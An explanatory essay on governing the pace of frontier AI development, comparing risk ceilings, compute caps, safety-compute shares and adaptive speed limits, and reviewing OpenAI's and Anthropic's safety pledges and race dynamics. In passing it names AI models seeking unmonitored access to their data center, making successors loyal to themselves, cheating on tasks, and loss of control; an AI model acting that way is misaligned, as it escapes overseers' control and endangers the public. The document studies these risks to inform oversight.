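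The calculation assumes development takes as long as it would at full speed, although a ceiling is supposed to slow it down. If the ceiling added a year, three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 0.9, which is a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. Keeping that chance at 40 percent would take a ceiling of about 0.57 percent a month. A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only if the number of months is also limited.

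Even 1 percent a month is a very loose limit by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A hazard of 1 percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse. The group still thinks companies might find the limit extremely difficult to meet. They might need written plans for a training run that produces a stronger model than expected, or for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to its own data center, and assessors would have to believe that the companies would follow those plans. Whether a company could stay under the limit and still finish by a deadline depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

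The advantage of a ceiling on risk is that anything that lowers risk helps a company comply. If a company discovers that a model has been trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a floor lets the company keep using that model as long as it meets the required compute shares. Under a ceiling, the company's estimated risk jumps, and the easiest way to lower it is probably to stop using the model until there is a fix. To stay under the ceiling, a company might also choose a training method that needs ten times as much compute but leaves the model's reasoning readable, and persuade its rivals to do the same.

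The group acknowledges that a monthly ceiling is a poor way to fund long-term research. For a company just below the ceiling, more monitoring helps at once, while a project that will lower the hazard in a year does nothing this month. The ceiling therefore pushes spending toward protection that lasts only while the funding continues. A company could meet its ceiling every month and still reach the most dangerous stage with little safety knowledge.

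### Compute caps or risk judgments

In August the AI Futures Project called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. It objected to constant compute shares because of the timing of the delay they produce and because they do nothing to reward safer methods. It still placed the ceiling last in its suggested order, because a ceiling takes more preparation and is easier to get wrong. A government could also use assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a cap that treats every company the same.

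By November the group's emphasis had changed. Larsen and Dean published their compute cap, and Lifland, reacting to Amodei, cited a recent post by the group, "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to Common Dreams, two of the group's researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, explained their reasoning in an essay published the same day as Amodei's. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models case by case is bound to fail, and companies could carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

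The two positions are strictly speaking compatible, because the first was about a well-run system and the second is about what regulators can manage now. But the group has changed its view of how to start. A ceiling that assessors apply badly may be worse than none, since it would give the public and the company's staff a reason to stop worrying.

Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices companies and governments make, and that the right choices can make it very small. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) aimed to slow capability growth enough for risk prevention to keep up. The November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. Blocking only those models whose safeguards have fallen behind fits this view, because it stops the dangerous project and lets careful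 work continue, whereas a cap slows both.

Lifland supports much of Amodei's plan, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and the power to block a model. They disagree more about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If Lifland is right, a rule that lets a company continue whenever its safeguards look adequate will let it continue too often. If Amodei is right that careful companies can solve the problem as they go, a cap would needlessly delay the benefits of safe models.

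Larsen and Dean also doubt that a cap would be enough. They say the extra year it would provide would most likely not prevent a takeover, and that governments should use that year to put a more durable system in place.

A cap still requires judgment, because an auditor has to decide whether a given experiment was capability research, and much safety research is partly that. But auditors who disagree can check the same record of which program ran on which chips, while two assessors who put a company's hazard at 0.2 and 5 percent have no such record to consult. Until someone finds a way to test estimates of catastrophic risk, that is a good reason to make a cap the main limit and to use assessors' judgments to stop particular models, where one clear sign of danger is enough.

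Waiting periods may be a practical compromise, since Amodei wants them and the AI Futures Project's forecasters like them. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately but its effect fades, while a waiting period does little at first and more as AI takes over the research. Elifland and romeo consider the two so close that if one is clearly more feasible, advocates should push for that one.

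## What can a developer promise before it knows how well safety research works?

The rules compared so far performed as well as they did partly because Gan's scenario assumes a particular level of safety productivity. Nobody has measured the actual level, so a developer has to choose a rule before it knows how much the rule will help.

The benefit of safety spending could depend heavily on how productive the research is. Gan calculates that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent at the assumed productivity, but would be 98 percent if research were only a quarter as productive. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent at customers' expense would lower the chance to 58 percent in the first case and 97 percent in the second. In both cases customers would lose about 11 percent of their services over the 18 months.

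### Three ways to choose

Suppose the developer considers losing those services as bad as a 6-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe. The table adds these 6 points to the chance of catastrophe, so lower numbers are better.

| Safety share | Research is weak | Research is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 98 | 75 |
| 14.5 percent | 103 | 64 |

A developer that uses expected value weights each column by the probability it assigns to that case. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low share averages 86.5 and the high share 83.5, so it chooses the high share. If it thinks weak research is more than about 69 percent likely, it chooses the low share. This is the natural method when the probabilities rest on evidence. Here they would be guesses, and a developer that wanted to spend less could justify it just by raising its guess for weak research from 65 to 75 percent.

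A developer that wants the best guarantee compares only the worst outcome in each row. These are 98 and 103, so it chooses the low share. It is a little perverse that the most cautious method recommends the least safety spending. This happens because the worst case is the one where safety research hardly works, which makes spending on it look like a waste.

Minimax regret, which Gan uses and credits to the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the choice with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one the developer could have made had it known the truth. The low share has no regret if research is weak and a regret of 11 points if it is strong. The high share has a regret of 5 points if research is weak and none if it is strong. The developer therefore chooses the high share, since its maximum regret is 5 points rather than 11.

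Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret can also give odd results, because adding an option the developer rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the developer could also abandon the project, and scores that at 80 if research is weak and 90 if it is strong, because in the strong case it would be giving up models it could have made safe. Abandoning has a maximum regret of 26, so the developer rejects it. But the low share's maximum regret is now 18, because abandoning would have been much better if research is weak, and the high share's is 23, so the developer switches from the high share to the low share.

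### A ceiling and a deadline together

Gan considers a regulator that wants to promise outsiders two things about a developer. The regulator wants both promises to hold at every level of safety productivity it can't rule out, including the worst.

One promise is to keep risk at or below 0.0492 a month. At that ceiling, the chance of catastrophe in a month is roughly 4.8 percent, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies if they split it equally. The other promise is to delay no more than 12 months at any level of capability, which gives the developer at most 30 months in all.

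Running the final model with no safety knowledge at all would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times before the developer finishes. With every chip on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. In general, if $h$ is the final model's hazard without safety knowledge, $c$ is the ceiling and $a$ is productivity relative to the assumed value, development has to last at least

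$$T \ge \frac{\ln(h/c)}{0.236\,a}$$

months, where 0.236 is the most safety knowledge a developer can gain in a month when $a$ is 1. Setting $T$ to 30 gives a minimum $a$ of 0.57. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work doesn't help, because the knowledge has to exist by the end and the developer can't produce it any faster.

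By the same formula, a regulator that can't rule out a productivity of one half has to raise the ceiling to about 0.08 a month or let development run to about 34 months. At a productivity of one quarter, the ceiling would have to be about 0.48 a month or the time allowed about 69 months.

The figure of 57 is uncertain, because Gan worked backward to it from the scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe and its assumptions about where the danger comes from. If the final model were ten times as dangerous as that figure implies, the minimum productivity would be 0.90, and if it were a tenth as dangerous, 0.25. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the minimum would be about 0.35 under the original ceiling, but it would stay at 0.57 if the regulator tightened the ceiling in proportion to the overall risk.

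### Learning first, then catching up

Even a productivity above 0.57 doesn't show that a developer can keep both promises, because the 17.2 months leave no chips for building the models. Gan describes one rule that works, learn-then-replay. For the first year, the developer puts every chip into safety research and builds no stronger models. It then follows the full-speed path, reaching each level of capability exactly a year late.

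The rule depends on growing compute. Suppose the developer starts with 100 units, which double every six months, and would use 50 of them for capability research at full speed. If it starts the same program a year later, it has 400 units, and the 50 it needs are 12.5 percent of the total. That share stays constant because the program's compute needs grow at the same rate as total compute. The developer can therefore run its original program with an eighth of its compute and use the other seven eighths for safety.

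At the assumed productivity, the year of learning provides about 4.1 halvings of the hazard and the 18 months of replay another 5.8, for a total of 9.9. The developer needs 6.8, one more than in the earlier calculation, because building the final model at full pace is as dangerous as running it. It can keep both promises if productivity is at least 6.8/9.9, or 0.69, of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a better rule would keep both.

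At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. By Gan's formulas, full speed at the same productivity would leave a chance of about 88 percent. Gan instead compares the 8 percent with 75 percent, which is the chance at full speed under the higher, assumed productivity. At that higher productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance.

The promises themselves provide very little of this protection. A developer that kept its hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than if it ran at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling until near the end. A regulator that cared about total risk would do better to cap cumulative hazard, although the same arithmetic about deadlines would apply.

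Customers bear the burden of learning how well safety research works. The table compares three versions of the rule, which differ in how long the learning lasts and how many chips go to safety afterward.

| Version | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
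| 12 months of learning, then all spare chips to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| 12 months of learning, then a 5% safety share | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then a 40% safety share | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because compute keeps doubling, so most of the services come near the end. The two-year column is closer to what a company would experience. In the top row the developer serves no customers for 30 months, yet Gan assumes that its chips keep doubling every six months. A company with no sales for that long would struggle to pay for the chips, and without the growth the replay would need half of all compute again. The bottom row is more believable, since customers get about 39 percent of compute once the learning ends, but it leaves no margin if research turns out weaker than assumed.

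The result also depends on how long development takes. If it took 36 months at full speed, the minimum productivity for the top row would fall to 0.59, but customers would lose 43 percent of five years of services.

### If early knowledge fades

Learn-then-replay puts a year of research into the weakest model the developer will have. If only half of that knowledge still protects the final model, the version with the lowest requirement needs a research productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, and the productivity Gan assumes would no longer be enough. In that case, no rule can keep the promises if productivity is below about 0.49, and nobody knows whether any rule can keep them between 0.49 and 1.07.

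One response is to learn later, on models closer to the final one. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' chips to safety, after which the developer resumes its original path. If all knowledge carries over, the best time to pause is at the very start, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half carries over, a pause near the start is still best but leaves a chance of about 31 percent. Waiting until about month 9 is better only if half the knowledge fades and safety research also becomes three times as productive, and it then leaves a 27 percent chance instead of 30.

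But if the pause is delayed, the hazard can exceed the ceiling before the pause begins. In that last case, with a ceiling of 0.15 a month (three times the original), the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the developer won't have learned enough to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard will already have passed the ceiling. No starting date works with the original ceiling.

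Gan also shows what happens if a regulator still enforces the ceiling after safety research proves less productive than assumed. At half the assumed productivity, a developer that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling reaches some milestones 33 months late, and the chance of catastrophe is 88 percent, compared with 94 percent at full speed. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay reaches 76 months and the chance of catastrophe is slightly higher than at full speed, 98.6 percent compared with 97.9, because the lower hazard lasts so much longer.

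By contrast, a developer that always spends 25 percent on safety and 7.7 percent on capability research finishes a year late, however productive its safety research is. If that research produced no knowledge at all and the chance of success at full speed were still 75 percent, the slower pace would raise the chance to about 80 percent.

### Committing to a fixed share

A developer can make a more modest promise by committing to a constant safety share, and Gan finds that not knowing how well research works does it little harm in most cases. Gan tests 13 versions of safety research. In some, research is a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive as assumed. In others, productivity triples as models improve, half of early knowledge fades, research speeds up with total compute, or the danger continues after the 18 months. In three versions, a fifth of safety compute also works as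 capability research. Some versions combine several changes.

For each version, Gan searched 11,804 combinations of constant shares for the one with the lowest risk that met the 11.5 percent cap on lost services and the 12-month deadline. Gan then looked for the combination with the smallest maximum regret across all 13 versions. This was 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers, assuming customers can use the chips that capability research frees when it ends.

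In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, this combination comes within 0.01 percentage points of the best informed choice. If customers can't use the freed chips, the best fixed combination takes some chips from capability research and comes within 0.15 points. The gap stays below 0.3 points with larger service budgets and reaches at most 1.13 points when Gan varies other assumptions, such as the length of development.

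The cap on services determines how much compute the developer can use for safety, and weak research doesn't change that amount. So a developer with a constant share does best by spending the whole budget, whether research is strong or weak.

This reasoning fails when safety research also speeds up development, an effect called capability spillover. Customers then get better models sooner, so they lose less from the same safety share. An informed developer would therefore spend more on safety. A developer that must stay within the cap whether or not there is spillover can't risk spending more, and its regret is as high as 5.9 percentage points. Under other assumptions, the maximum regret ranges from 7.2 to 10.7 points.

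These regrets are small, but they come on top of very large risks. In one version where the danger continues, the fixed combination leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Percentage points also understate improvements when the risk is near 100 percent. Reducing it from 97.9 to 96.8 percent raises the chance of survival by more than half, from 2.1 to 3.2 percent.

Gan's setup also assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is whether extra safety is worth the lost services at all. The developer in the two-by-two table above had to decide this, and a wrong decision lost it 5 or 11 points. Gan's regulator has already decided to give up 11.5 percent of services and only has to choose how to divide the chips. Once the budget is set, the result is a good reason to commit without waiting for more research on productivity, but it gives little guidance on how large the budget should be.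 The comparison also covers only constant shares, and in the baseline scenario a share that starts high and then falls does better than any of them.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

The developer in Gan's model commits once and never revises its commitment. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that keeps learning while a company scales up a technology that may be safe or harmful. Scaling is irreversible in their model. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to scale, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

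Both sides can learn by doing, since each increase in scale reveals something. In OpenAI's July break-in, for example, nobody knew what its agents would do until they were running. Both can also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear even without further scaling. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may scale in each period. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would scale if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It forbids scaling beyond the cap, adds no tax or subsidy below it, and revises it as the regulator learns more.

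For example, suppose society gains 10 from the next step if the technology is safe and loses 20 if it isn't, while the company gains 10 or loses only 5. The regulator thinks the chance of safety is 80 percent, so society's expected gain is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$, and the cap allows the step.

The company may know something the regulator doesn't. If it privately puts the chance of safety at 30 percent, it expects to lose 0.5 by continuing, so it stops short of the cap. Society would have expected to lose 11, so stopping is better for society too. Because the company is more eager to continue than society, any news bad enough to stop it is bad enough that society would also want to stop. Private information can therefore raise society's expected payoff above 4 but cannot lower it. No rule can guarantee more than 4, because the company might know nothing extra.

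Suppose that a further step has the same payoffs, but the regulator and the company both put the chance of safety at 60 percent. Society would expect to lose 2 and the company to gain 4. A tax of 3 wouldn't stop the company, but a cap would. The regulator could set a higher tax, but any tax might be too low because the regulator doesn't know what the company believes or how much of the harm the company bears. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) use "weak optimism" to mean enough confidence for the company to continue but not enough for society. They show that without a hard limit, the worst case is a company that stays just optimistic enough to take every step, and the harm to society can then grow without bound. This can easily happen when disasters are rare and large, because each month without a disaster makes everyone a little more confident.

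The speed limit also works without the regulator binding itself in advance, because each period's cap is what the regulator would choose at that moment anyway. A threat to impose a ten-year ban after any serious incident is different. Once an incident happens, the regulator may decide that a ban would do more harm than good, and a company that expects this will ignore the threat.

Assuming a finite number of technology levels, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this property among those that give the best guarantee against both unknown information and unknown preferences. The other rules have the same cap, but some in effect reward the company for scaling up to it. A regulator would later want to drop these rewards because they discourage the company from stopping early when it gets bad news.

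The proof covers the regulator's temptation to change its mind but not the company's temptation to cheat, because the model has a single company that can't exceed the cap and a regulator that always sees how far the company has scaled. A developer's board could use the same design for its own research teams, which usually know more than the board and may be keener to keep scaling, but it would need an equally reliable measure of how far they had scaled.

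The guarantee also protects against the worst case only in what the company might know and want. For the danger, the regulator uses expected value, as with the 80 percent above, so a regulator that is badly wrong about the danger will set a bad cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to a harmful technology that researchers may make safe while everyone waits, with success less likely at larger scales. A speed limit is still the best rule, but its level now depends on safety productivity, or how quickly researchers succeed. The theory therefore supports using a speed limit but doesn't determine what the limit should be.

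### What would pin productivity down

A developer could estimate the productivity of its safety research by freezing a model and measuring how often it fails a large set of safety tests. After its safety researchers had worked for a year with their usual share of compute, the developer would apply what they learned to the same model and measure again. If hazard changed in proportion to the failure rate, failures would fall by about 64 percent at the productivity Gan assumes. Learn-then-replay would need a fall of at least 51 percent. If the fall were less than 45 percent, no rule could meet both Gan's ceiling and deadline.

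Distinguishing 45 percent from 51 percent takes roughly 800 failures in the original test, if the failures are independent of one another. A developer that wanted the answer after three months would need about 9,000, because the difference would be much smaller at that point. Collecting this many is realistic for common failures, such as cheating on a task. Loss of control can't be counted this way, so outside assessors would have to judge how much a fall in common failures reduces the risk of it, and that judgment would be the least reliable part of the estimate.

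Results on the frozen model can't show whether knowledge carries over to stronger models. To find out, the developer would apply last year's methods unchanged to this year's model and check how much of the improvement remains. If about half does, the developer would not keep both promises with learn-then-replay at the productivity Gan assumes.

Outsiders would also need records that developers don't yet keep well. Gan lists records of the compute used for capability research, the compute that serves customers or sits idle, the pace of capability gains, and how fast particular safety work lowers assessed hazard. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent auditors of their safety controls. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, so the auditors have no target to check a company's safety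 compute against.

Which measurement to pay for depends on what the developer promises. If it promises a fixed share, Gan finds that at the 11.5 percent budget, learning whether safety work advances capability would cut the maximum regret from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether research is weak would not reduce it. If it promises a ceiling with a deadline, the lowest research productivity that the regulator can't rule out determines whether the promise is possible and how much it costs customers.

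## Will a developer keep its rule while rivals race?

Two leading developers have made public safety promises that outsiders can compare with what the developers did. In 2023, OpenAI promised a set amount of compute for safety work and, by several insiders' accounts, never delivered it. Anthropic promised to stop development if it couldn't make its models safe enough, then withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it had had to pause.

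### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research (Goldman 2024).

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received close to 20 percent. It got its chips from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One person said that nobody told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the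 last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise.

The promise was also for a fixed amount of compute, so OpenAI could have kept it while the share going to safety became tiny. If its compute doubled every six months, 20 percent of what it had in July 2023 would be 5 percent of what it had a year later, and less than 0.1 percent after four years.

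OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, replied that they wanted to put more effort into testing the models under development and less into theories about future ones. This preference is a reason to spend safety compute differently but doesn't explain why the team got so little.

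Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. That left the team without anyone who had enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. Either way, the pledge depended on a few executives' goodwill, and nobody outside the company could check it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

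Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 2.2 (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before the longer laboratory studies ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and it thought one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone.

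Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the main argument against pausing alone. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Landymore, *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*).

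Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a list of safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research, but only in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor close to having one can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither situation covers the case the company worries about, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

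Landymore called the justification spurious, arguing that a company that can't control its competitors can still set an example. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same threshold. The promise had therefore always been conditional, although Anthropic didn't correct people who thought otherwise. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. They prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one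 that the company would not keep, but they wish Anthropic had committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

Anthropic's early policy had a small rule of that kind, which set aside 1 percent of compute for drawing out what a model could do in tests. In October 2024 the company replaced the number with a general requirement.

### When rivals slow down without being forced

Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals won't slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down.

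Each firm in their model chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed $g < 1$. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises by a proportion $\alpha$ for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller proportion $\beta$ for each unit of its rival's.

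If both firms pace, they advance at speed $g$, level with the threshold, and run no risk. Racing adds $1-g$ to a firm's speed. When both race, this makes their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. When one firm speeds up and its rival's speed doesn't change, the firm's profit grows faster by $(1-g)\alpha$. The hazard determines what happens:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the extra profit outweighs the danger even if both race, so pacing cannot last.
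- Between the two values, both pacing and racing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing can last and constant racing cannot, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing for a while.

If the hazard changes with the gap, the firms compare these values with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 6 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. The lower value is then 0.5 percent a month and the upper one 3 percent. At a hazard of 1 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down, because a rival that expects a race will keep racing. Trying can cost little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches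 up, then resumes racing, earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing throughout.

Firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is weaker when each firm learns of the other's progress late. A firm that speeds up in secret for $L$ months builds a lead of $L(1-g)$ and keeps it even after its rival notices and starts to race. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, assuming that future profits are discounted at 1.5 percent a month and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

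| Hazard per month above the threshold | Longest delay in noticing at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.6% | 4 months |
| 1% | 18 months |
| 2% | 60 months |
| 4% | Pacing can last at any delay |

A few months of secrecy are enough to destroy pacing when the hazard is only just high enough to support it. Developers already use their strongest systems internally before releasing them to the public, so rivals have to guess how far ahead they are. Disagreement between firms about the hazard would be a further problem, which the model leaves out.

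Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the two values in the example would fall to 0.2 and 1.2 percent, and at a hazard of 2 percent the firms could no longer settle into a permanent race. Safety spending that speeds up research would therefore make pacing easier as well as reduce the hazard directly. But safety research in this model advances without funding from the firms, so the model cannot show whether they would fund enough of it. Starting late makes pacing harder. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and leave it exposed in the meantime.

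The firms count only their own lost profits, so a developer that also counted everyone else's losses would pace more readily than the table suggests.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the incentive to race into parts. Three labs go through the 18-month scenario, and each asks how much an extra month of delay would have to lower cumulative hazard to be worth it. Gan calls this amount the hurdle:

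$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of the industry's final value, and $\kappa$ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a prize share of one half and $\kappa$ at 0.075, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month.

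| Part of the hurdle | Size per month | Why it favors speed |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | Later profits are worth less |
| Harm to others | 0.50% | Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds |
| The contest | 7.5% | A head start takes winning odds from rivals |

If labs chose a single speed together, they would accept a month of delay to reduce the hazard by only 0.25 percent, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all go.

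The 7.5 percent comes from an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and chose the $\kappa$ that would make them do so. With that $\kappa$, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which is plausible but unmeasured. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, and discounting and harm to others make up nearly half of it.

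The effect on the chance of catastrophe is harder to divide between the contest and the harm to others, because the two reinforce each other. The chance is 75 percent when the labs race and would be 6 percent at the common speed that maximized their joint profit. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of that gap, but it would close only 39 percent if the labs already counted all the hazard they added. The average of these two shares is 65 percent, or 44 percent in the less dangerous case.

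The 6 percent chance comes from a slowdown that no government is likely to tolerate, in which the labs put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research and take 69 months instead of 18. If the delay could be at most a year, the chance would be 47 percent.

Racing can also undo part of a safety rule's benefit. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the labs take compute from customers and raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent, but it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had left capability research unchanged. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its labs earn nothing from customers before the race ends. But a safety floor with no limit on capability research still allows this response. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same gap, since it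 doesn't limit speed.

### People racing in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race by recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points.

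Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60 percent as at 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was imitation. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

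Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seems to disappear or even reverse.

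Real developers could cause a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, whereas these players' recklessness could hurt only themselves. Developers also have boards, regulators and much more time to think. Still, the imitation result fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, where a firm's best choice depends on its rival's. It also suggests that rivals could quickly copy one visible breach.

### Publishing the safety work

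The AI Futures Project would make companies publish what they do with their safety compute, to stop them from passing off capability research as safety research. Under Gan's model, this should work because the prize depends on arriving before the others, and a published discovery speeds everyone up equally, so it gives no one a lead.

Under the AI Futures Project's detailed version, companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, with prior approval. Safety researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any advance in capabilities was published. The group also sees merit in an alternative that keeps the research private. Auditors would check that it was safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in new models, and adjust the required share accordingly.

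Companies' reluctance to reveal their newest methods could make the published research much less useful. Suppose it halves what researchers learn about the newest models from the dedicated compute. By Gan's formula for safety learning, a 25 percent published share would then build useful knowledge only about 6 percent faster than an unrestricted 5 percent share, despite using five times the compute. Allowing some secrecy is therefore worthwhile, even though it makes cheating easier.

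Gan also considers having labs publish all their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take into account the full hazard its research added, so the labs in the model slow to the speed they would have chosen together. In practice, publication would be less effective because labs would keep some findings private and delay the rest. Gan also leaves out the benefit to foreign developers.

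*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker that developers could choose to use. It would help them share compute and data, charge them for the speed they gain, and spend the fees on alignment research. The scheme fails if too much of the funded research improves capabilities, because each deal would then speed up the race more than it improved safety.

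### Evaluators inside the companies

Published work can't show how many chips a company used for work it kept secret, so someone has to check from inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

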